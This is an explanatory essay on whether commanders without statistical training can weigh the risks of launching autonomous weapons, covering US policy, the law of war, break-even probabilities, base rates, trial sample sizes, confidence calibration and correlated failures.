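# Can a human overseer who is not a statistician judge whether launching an autonomous weapon is worth the risk?

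## The launch decision, the person who makes it and the rules that bind them

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. This definition follows the glossary of the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, the policy under which American forces develop and use such weapons. The overseer is the commander or operator who authorises or refuses the launch. Engineers and analysts can give the overseer only the odds of what the weapon will hit, but the law of war and the policies of many armed forces still leave the overseer to judge whether the expected military gain justifies the expected harm to civilians. Whether an overseer without statistical training can do this well is partly a question of law and arithmetic, but mostly an empirical question about human judgement.

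Under the directive, whether a weapon is autonomous depends on who selects the target, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but tanks of a given model do not. A weapon that searches for any tank of that model is therefore autonomous, even if an operator can watch it and call it off.

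Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, says there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means and argues for updating the Pentagon's definitions rather than replacing them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, proposes extending the term to the software that assigns targets to whole fleets of drones, because the choice of what to strike increasingly happens there. The paper also reports that no one has yet fielded a drone that plans its own route, finds its own target and chooses how to strike it, and that Russia's V2U comes closest. A few pages later, however, it describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. Narrower functions, such as automatic target recognition, are routine in Ukraine.

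### From planning to impact

A loitering munition is a drone that carries a warhead. It circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives on it. The Israeli Harpy, which homes on radar emissions, has worked roughly this way since the 1990s. Newer designs use a camera to search for the shape of a vehicle.

Suppose that an army brigade wants to destroy mobile rocket launchers that fire on its supply road from a farming district of about forty square kilometres. This example is invented, but the division of labour in it is typical. The launchers move every few hours, and enemy jamming prevents the brigade from steering a drone by radio over the district. The staff therefore propose a munition that will search for the launchers by itself.

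Intelligence analysts use satellite images a few hours old and intercepted radio traffic to estimate that three launchers are hidden in the district. They also report that it is harvest time and that tractors and grain lorries use the same tracks. Weapons specialists supply figures on how often the munition's software recognised a launcher in trials, how often it mistook another vehicle for one, how likely the warhead is to destroy what it hits, and how far from the impact a person in the open is still in danger. These figures go into a collateral damage estimate, the standard military procedure for predicting incidental harm, which is death, injury or damage to civilians and civilian objects from an attack on a military target. A legal adviser then tells the commander whether the plan looks lawful, but has no vote in the decision. The commander may ask for better images, shrink the search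 area, wait for nightfall or decide against launching.

If the commander goes ahead, the order specifies a class of target rather than a particular launcher, along with a box on the map, a time window of perhaps two hours, the number of munitions, and what a munition should do if it finds nothing. Someone also has to set the confidence score (the number the software attaches to each identification) above which the munition will attack. That setting determines how much doubt about a vehicle is tolerable. An engineer may have chosen it months earlier, in which case the overseer inherits it, possibly without knowing that there was a choice.

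Fifty minutes after launch, the camera picks up a long vehicle under some trees. The software compares the image with the patterns it has learned, the score passes the threshold, and the munition dives. No one has looked at the vehicle, and the track beside it may have filled with farm workers since launch. An operator with a working radio link could perhaps break off the attack, but the brigade chose this weapon because it did not expect to have a link.

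Most drone strikes in Ukraine still work differently. CSIS describes a typical mission there as three to six people for a single first-person-view drone: a pilot, an operator watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who makes the engagement call. That commander decides whether to strike one vehicle visible on a screen. The brigade commander has to approve, in advance, a rule for every vehicle that might turn up in forty square kilometres over two hours. With no vehicle to look at yet, the brigade commander has to rely on how often different outcomes occur. Some writers would place the human judgment even earlier, with the people who test and approve the weapon.

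### The legal tests

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty with more than 170 parties. The United States signed it but never ratified it, though it accepts many of its rules as customary law.

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A rocket launcher easily meets this definition, unlike a tractor at harvest. Article 51 also bans indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective. This bars the brigade from using a munition whose software cannot reliably tell launchers from farm machinery in that district, however well it performed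 on a desert test range.

An attack on a military target must also be proportionate. Article 51(5)(b) forbids an attack that may be expected to cause incidental harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage have to be forecast, and the treaty does not specify how much harm a given advantage justifies.

Article 57 also requires precautions from those who "plan or decide upon" an attack, which includes the staff as well as the commander. They must do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military objectives, choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm, and refrain from any attack that would fail the proportionality test. The article also requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. This duty is hard to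 meet with a weapon nobody can reach after launch, so in practice planners and commanders have to build the precautions into the order by setting a smaller area, a shorter time window or a higher threshold.

Article 50 requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about their status. Article 52(3) sets a similar presumption for objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. How much doubt triggers the rule is unsettled. The United Kingdom declared on ratifying the protocol that the rule applies only to substantial doubt that remains after the commander has assessed the available information, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. The Pentagon long denied that customary law contained any such presumption, then told commanders in a 2023 revision of its law of war manual to presume civilian status unless the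 information available indicates otherwise. None of these texts expresses doubt as a percentage. An autonomous weapon's threshold is a percentage, or something that looks like one, so whoever sets it decides numerically how much doubt is acceptable.

Courts measure the decision against what a reasonable commander would have done. The best-known version of the test comes from the Yugoslavia tribunal's 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. The judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the perpetrator's circumstances, "making reasonable use of the information available", could have expected excessive civilian casualties. The test depends on what could be expected at the time of the decision, so the outcome alone neither proves nor excuses a bad decision. If the information available is a set of error rates, making reasonable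 use of it would seem to require knowing what an error rate means. Because the test is objective, an officer who misread one could hardly use ignorance of statistics as a defence. No tribunal appears to have decided such a case.

A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the same tribunal's prosecutor thought it unlikely that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would assign the same relative values to military advantage and civilian injury. It also doubted that commanders with different backgrounds and combat histories would always agree with each other. It still chose the reasonable commander as the standard.

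The law treats civilian deaths from an attack on a military target differently from deaths caused by mistaking a civilian object for a target, so the two cannot be added together and weighed against the military gain. Suppose the munition destroys a launcher and the blast kills a farmer walking past. The farmer's death is incidental harm, and it was lawful if the planners expected harm on that scale and it was not excessive for the military advantage they anticipated. Now suppose the software misidentifies a tractor as a launcher and the munition kills its driver. There was no military target, so there is no advantage to weigh the driver's death against, and the value of destroying a launcher is no defence. The legal questions are whether those responsible reasonably believed that the weapon would attack launchers, whether they did everything feasible to make sure of it, and whether they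 respected the presumption of civilian status. An honest and reasonable mistake is normally not a crime.

Autonomous weapons blur this line in a way lawyers have not resolved. A soldier who shoots the wrong person has made a mistake about that person, but the brigade commander knows before launch that the munition will mistake a small share of tractors for launchers, without knowing which ones. If the "attack" is legally the whole launch, directed at launchers in the district, those foreseen errors look like incidental harm from attacking a military target and belong in the proportionality calculation. If each dive is a separate attack, every error is an attack on a civilian, and the foreseen error rate bears on whether the weapon was fit for use there at all. The cautious course is for the overseer to require both that the weapon is discriminating enough for this place and that the total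 expected harm is not excessive.

The US Department of Defense's glossary defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against persons or objects that commanders did not intend to target, and the term also covers unacceptable levels of collateral damage. According to the glossary, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not avoiding risk by never firing. The department thus openly acknowledges a trade-off between preventing unintended engagements and completing the mission, but the glossary does not specify what level is acceptable.

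### What policy demands of the overseer's understanding

Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that the people who order their use and the people who operate them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". In a 2018 paper, the US government described "appropriate" as a flexible term and said that no fixed level of judgment suits every context. The same adjective appears in British defence policy ("appropriate human oversight") and NATO's principles ("appropriate levels of judgment and care"), both quoted by The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site.

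The Department of Defense is more specific, up to a point, about what the overseer must know. The military services must certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities, doctrine and procedures. They must also set up training and review it periodically, so that both operators and commanders understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of the weapon's autonomy in realistic operating conditions, including what an adversary may do to it. Before fielding, three senior officials must verify that this training is available and in use. The certification covers operators, whom the glossary defines as people who operate a platform or weapon system. A commander who authorises a launch without touching the controls therefore needs to understand the weapon, but nobody has to certify that he or she does.

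The directive nearly always treats probability as a matter for testers and designers. They must minimise the probability and consequences of failures, and the Pentagon's research office must oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. The directive contains nothing on statistical training for the people who launch the weapons. It requires the interface to be readily understandable to trained operators, give transparent feedback on the system's status, and offer clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A display could meet all these requirements without showing how often the weapon attacks the wrong target.

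On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the review aims to keep autonomous weapons within the chain of command. The journal also says commanders at every level remain personally accountable for certain obligations, though these concern censorship, ideological bias and surveillance rather than civilian deaths. A week after the memorandum, Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary to ask what would offset the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment.

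A defence official gave the Pentagon's reply to such worries in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 text, which defines autonomous weapons as those that operate without further operator input after activation and sets out how to get them approved. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the update, but that it would be useful for Congress to write the human role into law. A Senate defence bill would do something similar by barring the use of AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not specify what that judgment would consist of. The 90 days ran out in early September, and no revised directive appears to have become public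 by early December 2026, so the 2023 wording remains the best guide to what American policy expects of an overseer.

The offices meant to put that wording into practice are short of staff. The directive ties the use of AI in weapons to the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan. Congressional auditors found that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts remained incomplete in April 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The division in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

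The most explicit international statement on what an overseer should understand is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which Washington launched in February 2023 and more than fifty states have endorsed. Under its training clause, which is not binding, states should train the people who use *or approve the use of* military AI to understand its capabilities and limitations well enough to make judgments suited to the context. The training should also reduce the risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong. Unlike the American certification rule, the clause covers the commander as well as the operator. It addresses automation bias as well as knowledge because a person can know a system's specifications by heart and still defer to it too readily.

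A United Nations group of government experts has worked on autonomous weapons since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In 2023 the group agreed that states should limit the weapons' targets and the duration, area and scale of their use, and should give human users appropriate training and instructions. Its later draft, known as the rolling text, centred on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". These phrases serve roughly the same purpose as the Pentagon's and are no more precise about what the human must understand.

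The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that a growing number of states and non-governmental organisations want regulation or a ban on ethical grounds, and by November campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. The convention works by consensus, so opposition from the United States and Russia, among others, blocked a mandate for treaty negotiations at its review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. Russia held that existing law already covers the matter, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about two in the morning on the final night, the draft text was still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions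 and restrictions". An hour and a half later, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. At the end of 2026, no treaty specific to autonomous weapons prescribes what an overseer must know.

### Three abilities, and the officer who needs them

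The brigade's launch requires at least three abilities, all covered in these texts by the single word "judgment." A person may have any one of them without the others.

Part of the commander's judgement is understanding the probabilities. The weapons specialists report that the software recognised 95 out of 100 launchers in trials. The commander has to understand that this figure alone is not enough to work out how many of the vehicles the munition attacks will be launchers, because that also depends on how many tractors are in the district. This question has a correct numerical answer, so someone can check whether the commander got it right.

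Weighing harm against gain is a different kind of task, because two commanders may agree on every number, including the chance of killing a farm worker, and still disagree on whether disabling a launcher is worth it. There is no list of correct answers to check against, but some ways of deciding are better than others. One can at least check whether a commander gives the same answer to the same case twice, whether the answer changes when only the wording does, and whether it falls within the range that other reasonable commanders would accept.

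The remaining ability is knowing when to rely on what the system reports and when to doubt it. Before launch, the system may recommend a search area or predict a success rate. With a radio link, it may also draw a box around a vehicle on a screen. An officer who fully understands the trial results may still accept a recommendation that they don't support well, such as one for a muddy district when the trials took place on sand. Another may refuse a good recommendation after seeing the system fail once. The Political Declaration's mention of automation bias concerns this ability. The law of proportionality is mainly about weighing, and the American duty to understand "capabilities and limitations" relates to the probabilities without mentioning them explicitly.

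Military overseers who are not statisticians are still used to working with numbers. Gunnery officers use tables of how widely shells scatter, and logisticians plan with consumption rates. Their formal schooling in probability varies. The US Army generally requires its officers to have a bachelor's degree, but in almost any subject. Every West Point cadet takes a course in probability and statistics, but most new officers come through university programmes or officer candidate school, and whether they have studied probability depends on the courses they took. The British Army accepts officer cadets straight from school, and their year at Sandhurst is mostly about leadership and tactics. Officers are around forty when they command a battalion or brigade, so any statistics course they took was probably some twenty years earlier.

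Armies do employ people with statistical training. In the US Army, operations research officers build and test this kind of model. They tend to work in higher headquarters and analysis agencies, so a brigade commander with two hours to decide about a launch would not normally have such an officer available.

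## The arithmetic behind a launch decision

An operations research officer could do the sums for the brigade's launch on one sheet of paper. The first sum is easier to see in a smaller case, which Daniel Eichler, a US Air Force pilot, and Ronald Thompson, a data engineer, invented for *59 Percent Likely Hostile*, an essay in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks. A reconnaissance soldier sends a pocket-sized drone down the trail ahead of his platoon. Fifteen minutes later, his tablet displays a warning that three adult males are a kilometre away and closing, with an estimated 59 percent chance of being hostile based on their location, activity and appearance. He can investigate further, pass the track to a remotely piloted aircraft or coordinate a strike.

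Eichler and Thompson expect some soldiers to treat 59 percent as a coin toss and others to treat it as well over half and bound to happen. They take it to mean that in 100 such cases the group would be hostile in 59 and not in the other 41. That is right, but it doesn't settle whether the soldier should strike, which also depends on what a correct strike would achieve and what harm a mistaken one would do.

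### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that the target is real. Let B be the benefit of striking a real target, compared with leaving it alone, and H the harm of striking something that is not a target, again compared with leaving it alone. Both have to be on the same scale, though any scale will do. Over many such cases, striking gains p × B on average and costs (1 − p) × H. It comes out ahead when

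p × B > (1 − p) × H, or, rearranged, p > H / (H + B).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. It is 50 percent if a wrongful strike is as bad as a correct one is good, 91 percent if a wrongful strike is ten times as bad, and 99 percent if it is a hundred times as bad.

Odds are often easier to think in than percentages. A 59 percent chance is odds of 59 to 41, or about 1.44 to 1, so on this model the soldier should strike only if H is less than about 1.44 times B. He would have to believe that killing three harmless men is less than one and a half times as bad as killing three enemies is good, which makes 59 percent look much weaker than it did on the tablet.

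Doctors have used the same rule since Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published it in 1975, as *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* recounts. For a doctor, p is the probability that the patient has the disease, B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient, and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), which is the same formula in another form. It also lists the formula's assumptions, which are that the values placed on the outcomes do not depend on the probability and that no further test is available.

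The soldier's case doesn't meet the second assumption, because he can also investigate further. Suppose H is exactly 1.44 times B, so that striking and holding back both have an average value of zero. If a closer look could settle whether the men are hostile, he would strike only in the 59 cases out of 100 where they are, for an average gain of 0.59 × B. Information is most valuable when the choice is this close. The look is worth taking unless the delay and the added danger to the platoon outweigh that gain.

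The break-even rule models a gamble and is not the legal test. In a report on an expert meeting, the ICRC, the Red Cross body that acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, treats feasible precautions as a separate condition. The formula has no term for them, so a strike could clear the break-even point and still be unlawful because the soldier could have sent the drone back for a closer look. Lawyers also do not usually read "excessive" as simply "greater than". H is the harm of hitting people who were never a lawful target, and a large B does not legally excuse that harm. The model counts harm to bystanders near a genuine target as a deduction from B.

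### Why a 95 percent detection rate can mean 28 percent

The soldier gets a probability for the people in front of him, but the brigade commander gets only the detection rate from the trials, 95 launchers out of 100. To calculate p, the commander also needs to know how often the software marks a harmless vehicle as a launcher, say 5 percent of the time, and the base rate, which is the share of vehicles in the district that really are launchers. Suppose the district holds 200 vehicles and 4 of them are launchers, one more than the analysts first estimated, to keep the numbers round.

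If the munitions examine all 200 vehicles, they will mark about 3.8 of the 4 launchers and about 9.8 of the 196 other vehicles. Only 3.8 of those 13.6 marks are right, so the positive predictive value, the share of marked objects that really are targets, is 28 percent. About seven dives in ten would be at a tractor or a grain lorry, even though the munition finds 95 percent of launchers and correctly passes over 95 percent of everything else.

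False marks outnumber correct ones because there are 49 harmless vehicles for every launcher, so even a 5 percent error rate on the harmless vehicles produces about ten false marks. Improving detection barely helps, since even if a munition found all four launchers, only 29 percent of its marks would be correct. Cutting that error rate to 0.5 percent leaves about one false mark instead of ten and raises the positive predictive value to about 80 percent. A single figure for "accuracy" is even less useful here, because software that never marked anything would classify 196 of the 200 vehicles correctly, an accuracy of 98 percent.

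The base rate matters as much as the false marks. The table shows what share of the marked vehicles would be launchers, with the detection rate held at 95 percent.

| Launchers among 200 vehicles | With 5% false marks | With 0.5% false marks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 49% |
| 2 | 16% | 66% |
| 4 | 28% | 80% |
| 8 | 44% | 89% |
| 40 | 83% | 98% |

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) gives the general formula in a model of an autonomous weapon with a human supervisor. The chance that the software marks a random object is the share of targets times the detection rate, plus the share of non-targets times the false-mark rate. Dividing the first product by that sum gives the positive predictive value. In the paper's numerical example, one object in five is a target, as in the bottom row of the table. The brigade's munition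 would look very good at that share, which is ten times the share in the farming district.

If a marked vehicle has a 28 percent chance of being a launcher, the odds are 3.8 to 9.8. By the break-even rule, a dive is then worth it only if hitting a harmless vehicle is less than two fifths as bad as destroying a launcher is good. At 80 percent, hitting a harmless vehicle could be almost four times as bad and the dive would still be worth it. With a tenfold cut in false marks, a commander can put ten times as much weight on the tractor driver's life and still accept the weapon.

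The brigade might get that cut from better software. It might also get it by raising the threshold on its current software, but the munition would then miss more launchers. Douer and Meyer assume that the evidence for targets and for non-targets follows two overlapping bell curves, with the threshold as a line drawn across both. On that assumption, raising the threshold enough to cut false marks from 5 percent to 0.5 percent would also cut detection from 95 percent to about 76 percent. The munition would miss roughly one launcher in four, and about 76 percent of its marks would be right. Whether that is worthwhile depends again on B and H.

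Every threshold implies a ratio of harm to benefit, whether or not anyone wrote it down. If a munition attacks when the probability of a correct strike is 80 percent or more, whoever chose that setting has in effect decided that a wrongful strike is four times as bad as a correct one is good. A commander who thinks it is twenty times as bad needs a threshold of 95 percent. In Douer and Meyer's example, the harm of a wrongful engagement is only two thirds of the benefit of a correct one, which puts the break-even point at 40 percent. They chose the figure for illustration. Designers and operators may value the outcomes differently, as they also point out, so an overseer who keeps the designer's threshold is applying the designer's values.

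The base rate is itself an estimate. A similar problem arises in search theory, which planners have used in civil and military searches. An analyst maps where the lost object probably is, then works out the plan that would find it fastest if the map were right. Hong (2023), in *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan*, proved that, under mild conditions, for any such map there is another whose plan has a better real chance of success at every moment. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) shows that the real chance may never equal the stated one. Both approach certainty if the search goes on long enough, but a munition with a two-hour window may run out of time first. These theorems are about searching for a single object, not telling launchers from tractors, but the brigade's 28 percent also depends on an analyst's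 estimate. It falls to 16 percent if there are two launchers rather than four.

### What a clean set of trials proves

The false-mark rate has to come from trials, and people tend to overestimate what trials prove. Suppose testers show the software 60 tractors and it mistakes none for a launcher. The true error rate might be zero, but it might also be 2 percent, since software with that error rate would get through 60 tractors without a mistake about 30 percent of the time.

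If the software's true error rate is r, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − r)^n. To set an upper limit on r, statisticians usually find the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent and treat anything higher as implausible. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a paper on small medical trials, gives the exact limit as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n unless n is very small. With 60 clean trials, the limit is about 3/60, or 5 percent. The brigade's testers could therefore have a perfect record on 60 tractors and still not be able to rule out the error rate that made seven dives in ten wrong.

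Drug safety specialists call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, they use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in a trial, and it works for subgroups too. For the weapon, if only 10 of the 60 tractors stood in poor light, the clean record rules out only error rates above about 26 percent in those conditions.

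It takes many trials to show that a failure rate is low. *M85*, a study of a cluster bomblet by King, Dullum and Østern (2007), tabulates how many. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3 percent takes 99 trials without a failure. For 1 percent it takes 299, and for 0.1 percent, 2,995. A single failure raises the requirement for 1 percent from 299 to 473. By the same formula, showing that the brigade's munition has a false-mark rate below 0.5 percent, the rate that made it acceptable, would take about 600 trials without a mistake. Each trial would need a different harmless vehicle, because 600 pictures of the same tractor would not count as 600 trials. Software whose true rate was exactly 0.5 percent would pass that test only one time in twenty.

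The 95 percent is easy to misread. King and colleagues, one of whom is the chief scientist of Norway's defence research establishment, explain it as a less than 5 percent probability that the claim is false. Strictly, it means that if the claim were false, the trials would produce a result this good less than 5 percent of the time. The probability that the claim is false also depends on how plausible it was before the trials, which is the base-rate problem again.

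### Why the next battlefield may differ from the test range

The M85, a bomblet that artillery shells scatter over a target, is a useful case because its trials were large enough to make sampling error very small. Each bomblet has a self-destruct device in case it fails to explode on impact. In 2006 the Norwegian army fired 9,408 of them on a test range, and 104, or 1.11 percent, failed to explode. With that many trials, chance could have shifted the result by only about two tenths of a percentage point either way. Israel fired M85s into southern Lebanon the same year. At the three sites where King and colleagues had enough data for firm conclusions, the failure rates were 9.6, 11.5 and 12.2 percent.

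The Norwegian range was a gently sloping field of sand and gravel. Hard ground sets off the impact fuze, so the backup self-destruct device is rarely needed. Norwegian People's Aid, the humanitarian organisation that published the study, counted only 35 cases in more than 9,300 drops in which the device was needed, and it failed in one of every four. A Lebanese olive grove has softer ground and is full of branches. The Israeli bomblets were also six or seven years older than the Norwegian ones. The range average also combined two different failure rates, 0.92 percent with the smaller propellant charge and 1.47 percent with the larger.

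Norwegian People's Aid campaigns for the ban on cluster munitions, and the Lebanese rates come from surveys of strike sites rather than controlled firings. But a tenfold gap is far too large for sampling error to explain, and the US Government Accountability Office has also noted that dud rates may differ between combat and acceptance tests. Norwegian People's Aid's *Record clearance of cluster munitions achieved* maintains that no newer submunition has disproved the finding. A reassuring test figure can also change how people behave. King and colleagues cite Human Rights Watch's conclusion that the promise of a low failure rate "lulled" British forces in Iraq into taking less care with the M85.

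Accuracy figures for recognition software have the same weakness as dud rates. Developers usually measure the software's performance on examples they have held back from the training data. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) explains that applying the result to new cases assumes they will resemble the old ones. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of software that finds flooded buildings in aerial photographs. Software trained on images of Houston might not work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. According to Pentagon figures in Air Force Times, Maven, the American military's targeting platform, identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time overall, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor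 visibility, Maven was correct less than 30 percent of the time.

An average can also hide a group on which the software always fails. At an army workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023), Aaron Roth, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out that a method that is right for 95 percent of people may be wrong for every member of a group that makes up less than 5 percent of them. If ten of the 196 harmless vehicles in the farming district were grain lorries with a long unloading pipe, the software could mark all ten and none of the others. Its false-mark rate would then be about 5 percent overall but 100 percent for those lorries.

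Testers can look for such groups, but they cannot try everything. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) recalls that when eight American F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down as they crossed the international date line. People knew about the date line, but testing had not revealed its effect on the software.

In war, an enemy also works to make test results obsolete. Excalibur is an American satellite-guided artillery shell. A confidential Ukrainian assessment described in the Sun Journal found that more than half the shells hit their targets in early 2023, but fewer than 10 percent did within months, and attributed the drop to Russian jamming. The assessment covered nearly 3,000 shells, according to the Kyiv Post. The final rate is uncertain because, according to the assessment, Ukrainian gunners fired far fewer shells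 later on and observers missed many of the impacts. Still, accuracy fell so far that Ukraine stopped using the shell, two artillery commanders said in a report carried by The Japan Times (2024). A commander who relied on the January figure in August would have greatly overestimated the shell's accuracy, even though the shell itself had not changed.

### When a confidence score is not a probability

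The break-even rule treats the 59 on the soldier's tablet as a probability, but it may be only a confidence score, which a recognition program typically computes from how well an image fits the patterns it learned in training. Such scores are calibrated only if they match real frequencies, for example if nine in ten vehicles that score 90 percent turn out to be launchers. The only way to check this is to collect many scored cases, find out what each object really was, and count how many at each score were launchers.

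An experimental US Air Force targeting program was far less accurate than its confidence score implied. Its developers trained it on images of a single surface-to-surface missile taken at a slant, then gave it images of several missiles taken from almost directly overhead. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports Major General Daniel Simpson's estimate that the program was right perhaps 25 percent of the time, while its confidence was 90 percent. He called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. Under the break-even rule, a true 90 percent chance of success would justify a strike even if a mistake were nearly nine times as bad as a success was good. At a true 25 percent, a mistake would have to be less than a third as bad as a success was good. An overseer who trusted the score would have overestimated the acceptable harm by a factor of 27.

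A model's confidence score does not reliably fall when the input is unfamiliar. Stadelmann and colleagues explain that a model still produces an answer for cases far from its training data, but that answer may be little better than a guess. Scharre describes an experiment in which image-recognition networks identified patterns of wavy lines as animals and other objects with more than 99.6 percent confidence. Engineers have methods for correcting scores and flagging unfamiliar inputs, but Stadelmann and colleagues note that these take expertise and computing power, and that many existing systems lack these methods.

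Even a score that was perfectly calibrated in trials can be badly off in the field, because the base rate has changed. Suppose half the vehicles on the test range were launchers, and nine of every ten vehicles that scored 90 percent were launchers. In the farming district there are 49 harmless vehicles for each launcher instead of one. If the vehicles look just as they did on the range, then for every 9 launchers that score 90 percent, 49 harmless vehicles will too. The true probability is 9 in 58, or about 16 percent. Similarly, a score of 59 percent would mean about 3 percent. To correct the score, the soldier would need to know what mix of vehicles the tablet's designers assumed, which isn't shown on the screen.

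### Many launches of the same weapon

The chance of a wrongful strike grows with repeated launches. Suppose that testing, a small search area and a high threshold have reduced it to 1 percent per launch. Over 100 independent launches, the chance of no wrongful strike is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37 percent, so the chance of at least one is 63 percent. That chance passes 50 percent at the 69th launch. Stadelmann and colleagues give a civilian example, an inspection system that misjudges 5 percent of images. If each item takes 30 images to inspect, the chance of at least one error per item is 78.5 percent.

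Even a small error rate can produce many wrongful strikes in a large campaign. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days in 2026, according to a White House count in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Those were not autonomous launches, but a 1 percent error rate across that many targets would mean about 130 wrongful strikes. Norwegian People's Aid makes a similar calculation for Lebanon, where a 1 percent failure rate across all the cluster munitions used in 2006 would still have left roughly 40,000 unexploded bomblets.

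If each launch is worthwhile on the break-even rule, a hundred launches together are too, because the expected benefit grows along with the expected harm. A brigade commander who launches twice will probably never see a wrongful strike, but the headquarters that approved the weapon for the whole army should expect such strikes and plan for them. This calculation changes if the first wrongful strike does disproportionate damage, for instance by widening the war.

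The 63 percent figure holds only if the launches are independent, so that an error in one makes an error in the next no more likely. Launches that rely on the same software are not independent because, as Scharre points out, a flaw in one weapon is probably present in every identical weapon. He adds that flaws are hard to avoid. By his figures, rigorous testing has in some cases reduced errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. Even at the lower rate, a program with 20 million lines, about the size of the F-35 fighter's, would contain about 2,000 errors, most of them harmless, and every aircraft running it would have the same ones.

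Two fleets of 100 munitions can both average one wrongful strike per 100 launches but differ greatly in their chance of many wrongful strikes at once. In the first fleet, errors are independent. The chance of at least one wrongful strike in 100 launches is 63 percent, but the chance of ten or more is less than one in ten million. In the second, all the errors come from a single fault that makes every munition attack the wrong target under certain conditions, such as low sun on wet metal, which occur on one day in a hundred. If the army launches all 100 munitions on the same day, there is a 99 percent chance of no wrongful strikes and a 1 percent chance of 100. Both fleets have the same error rate in the test report. Real fleets fall somewhere between the two.

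A shared fault also makes experience a worse guide. A hundred launches without error in dry weather are not a hundred trials of how the weapon behaves in wet weather, so the rule of three no longer applies. The F-22s at the date line had a weakness in common, as did the Excalibur shells under jamming. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes how a Patriot classified a British Tornado as a missile and shot it down, and every battery using the same rules may have had the same weakness. The brigade can limit the harm from a shared fault without any mathematics by launching munitions one at a time and checking each result before sending the next. With ten munitions, the fault may then cause one wrongful strike instead of the ten it may cause if they are all launched together.

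### Which steps need a specialist

An officer without statistical training can use the break-even rule. Doctors mostly apply it without the formula, as *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes. They treat suspected malaria even when it is not very likely, because delay can kill, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. A commander can do much the same by deciding how many harmless vehicles they would accept hitting in order to destroy ten launchers, a judgment that a statistician is no better qualified to make.

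An officer without statistical training can also follow the vehicle count once someone has laid it out as 4 launchers and 196 other vehicles, a format that researchers call natural frequencies. Thinking to count this way unprompted is harder, and experiments have repeatedly found that people leave out the base rate. The rule of three takes a single division. Multiplying 100 launches by 1 percent to get one expected wrongful strike is just as easy, but working out the 63 percent chance of at least one takes a calculator and the knowledge that the answer is not 100 percent. The officer can also ask where the trials took place, what the ground and the light were like, and whether the enemy has changed anything since.

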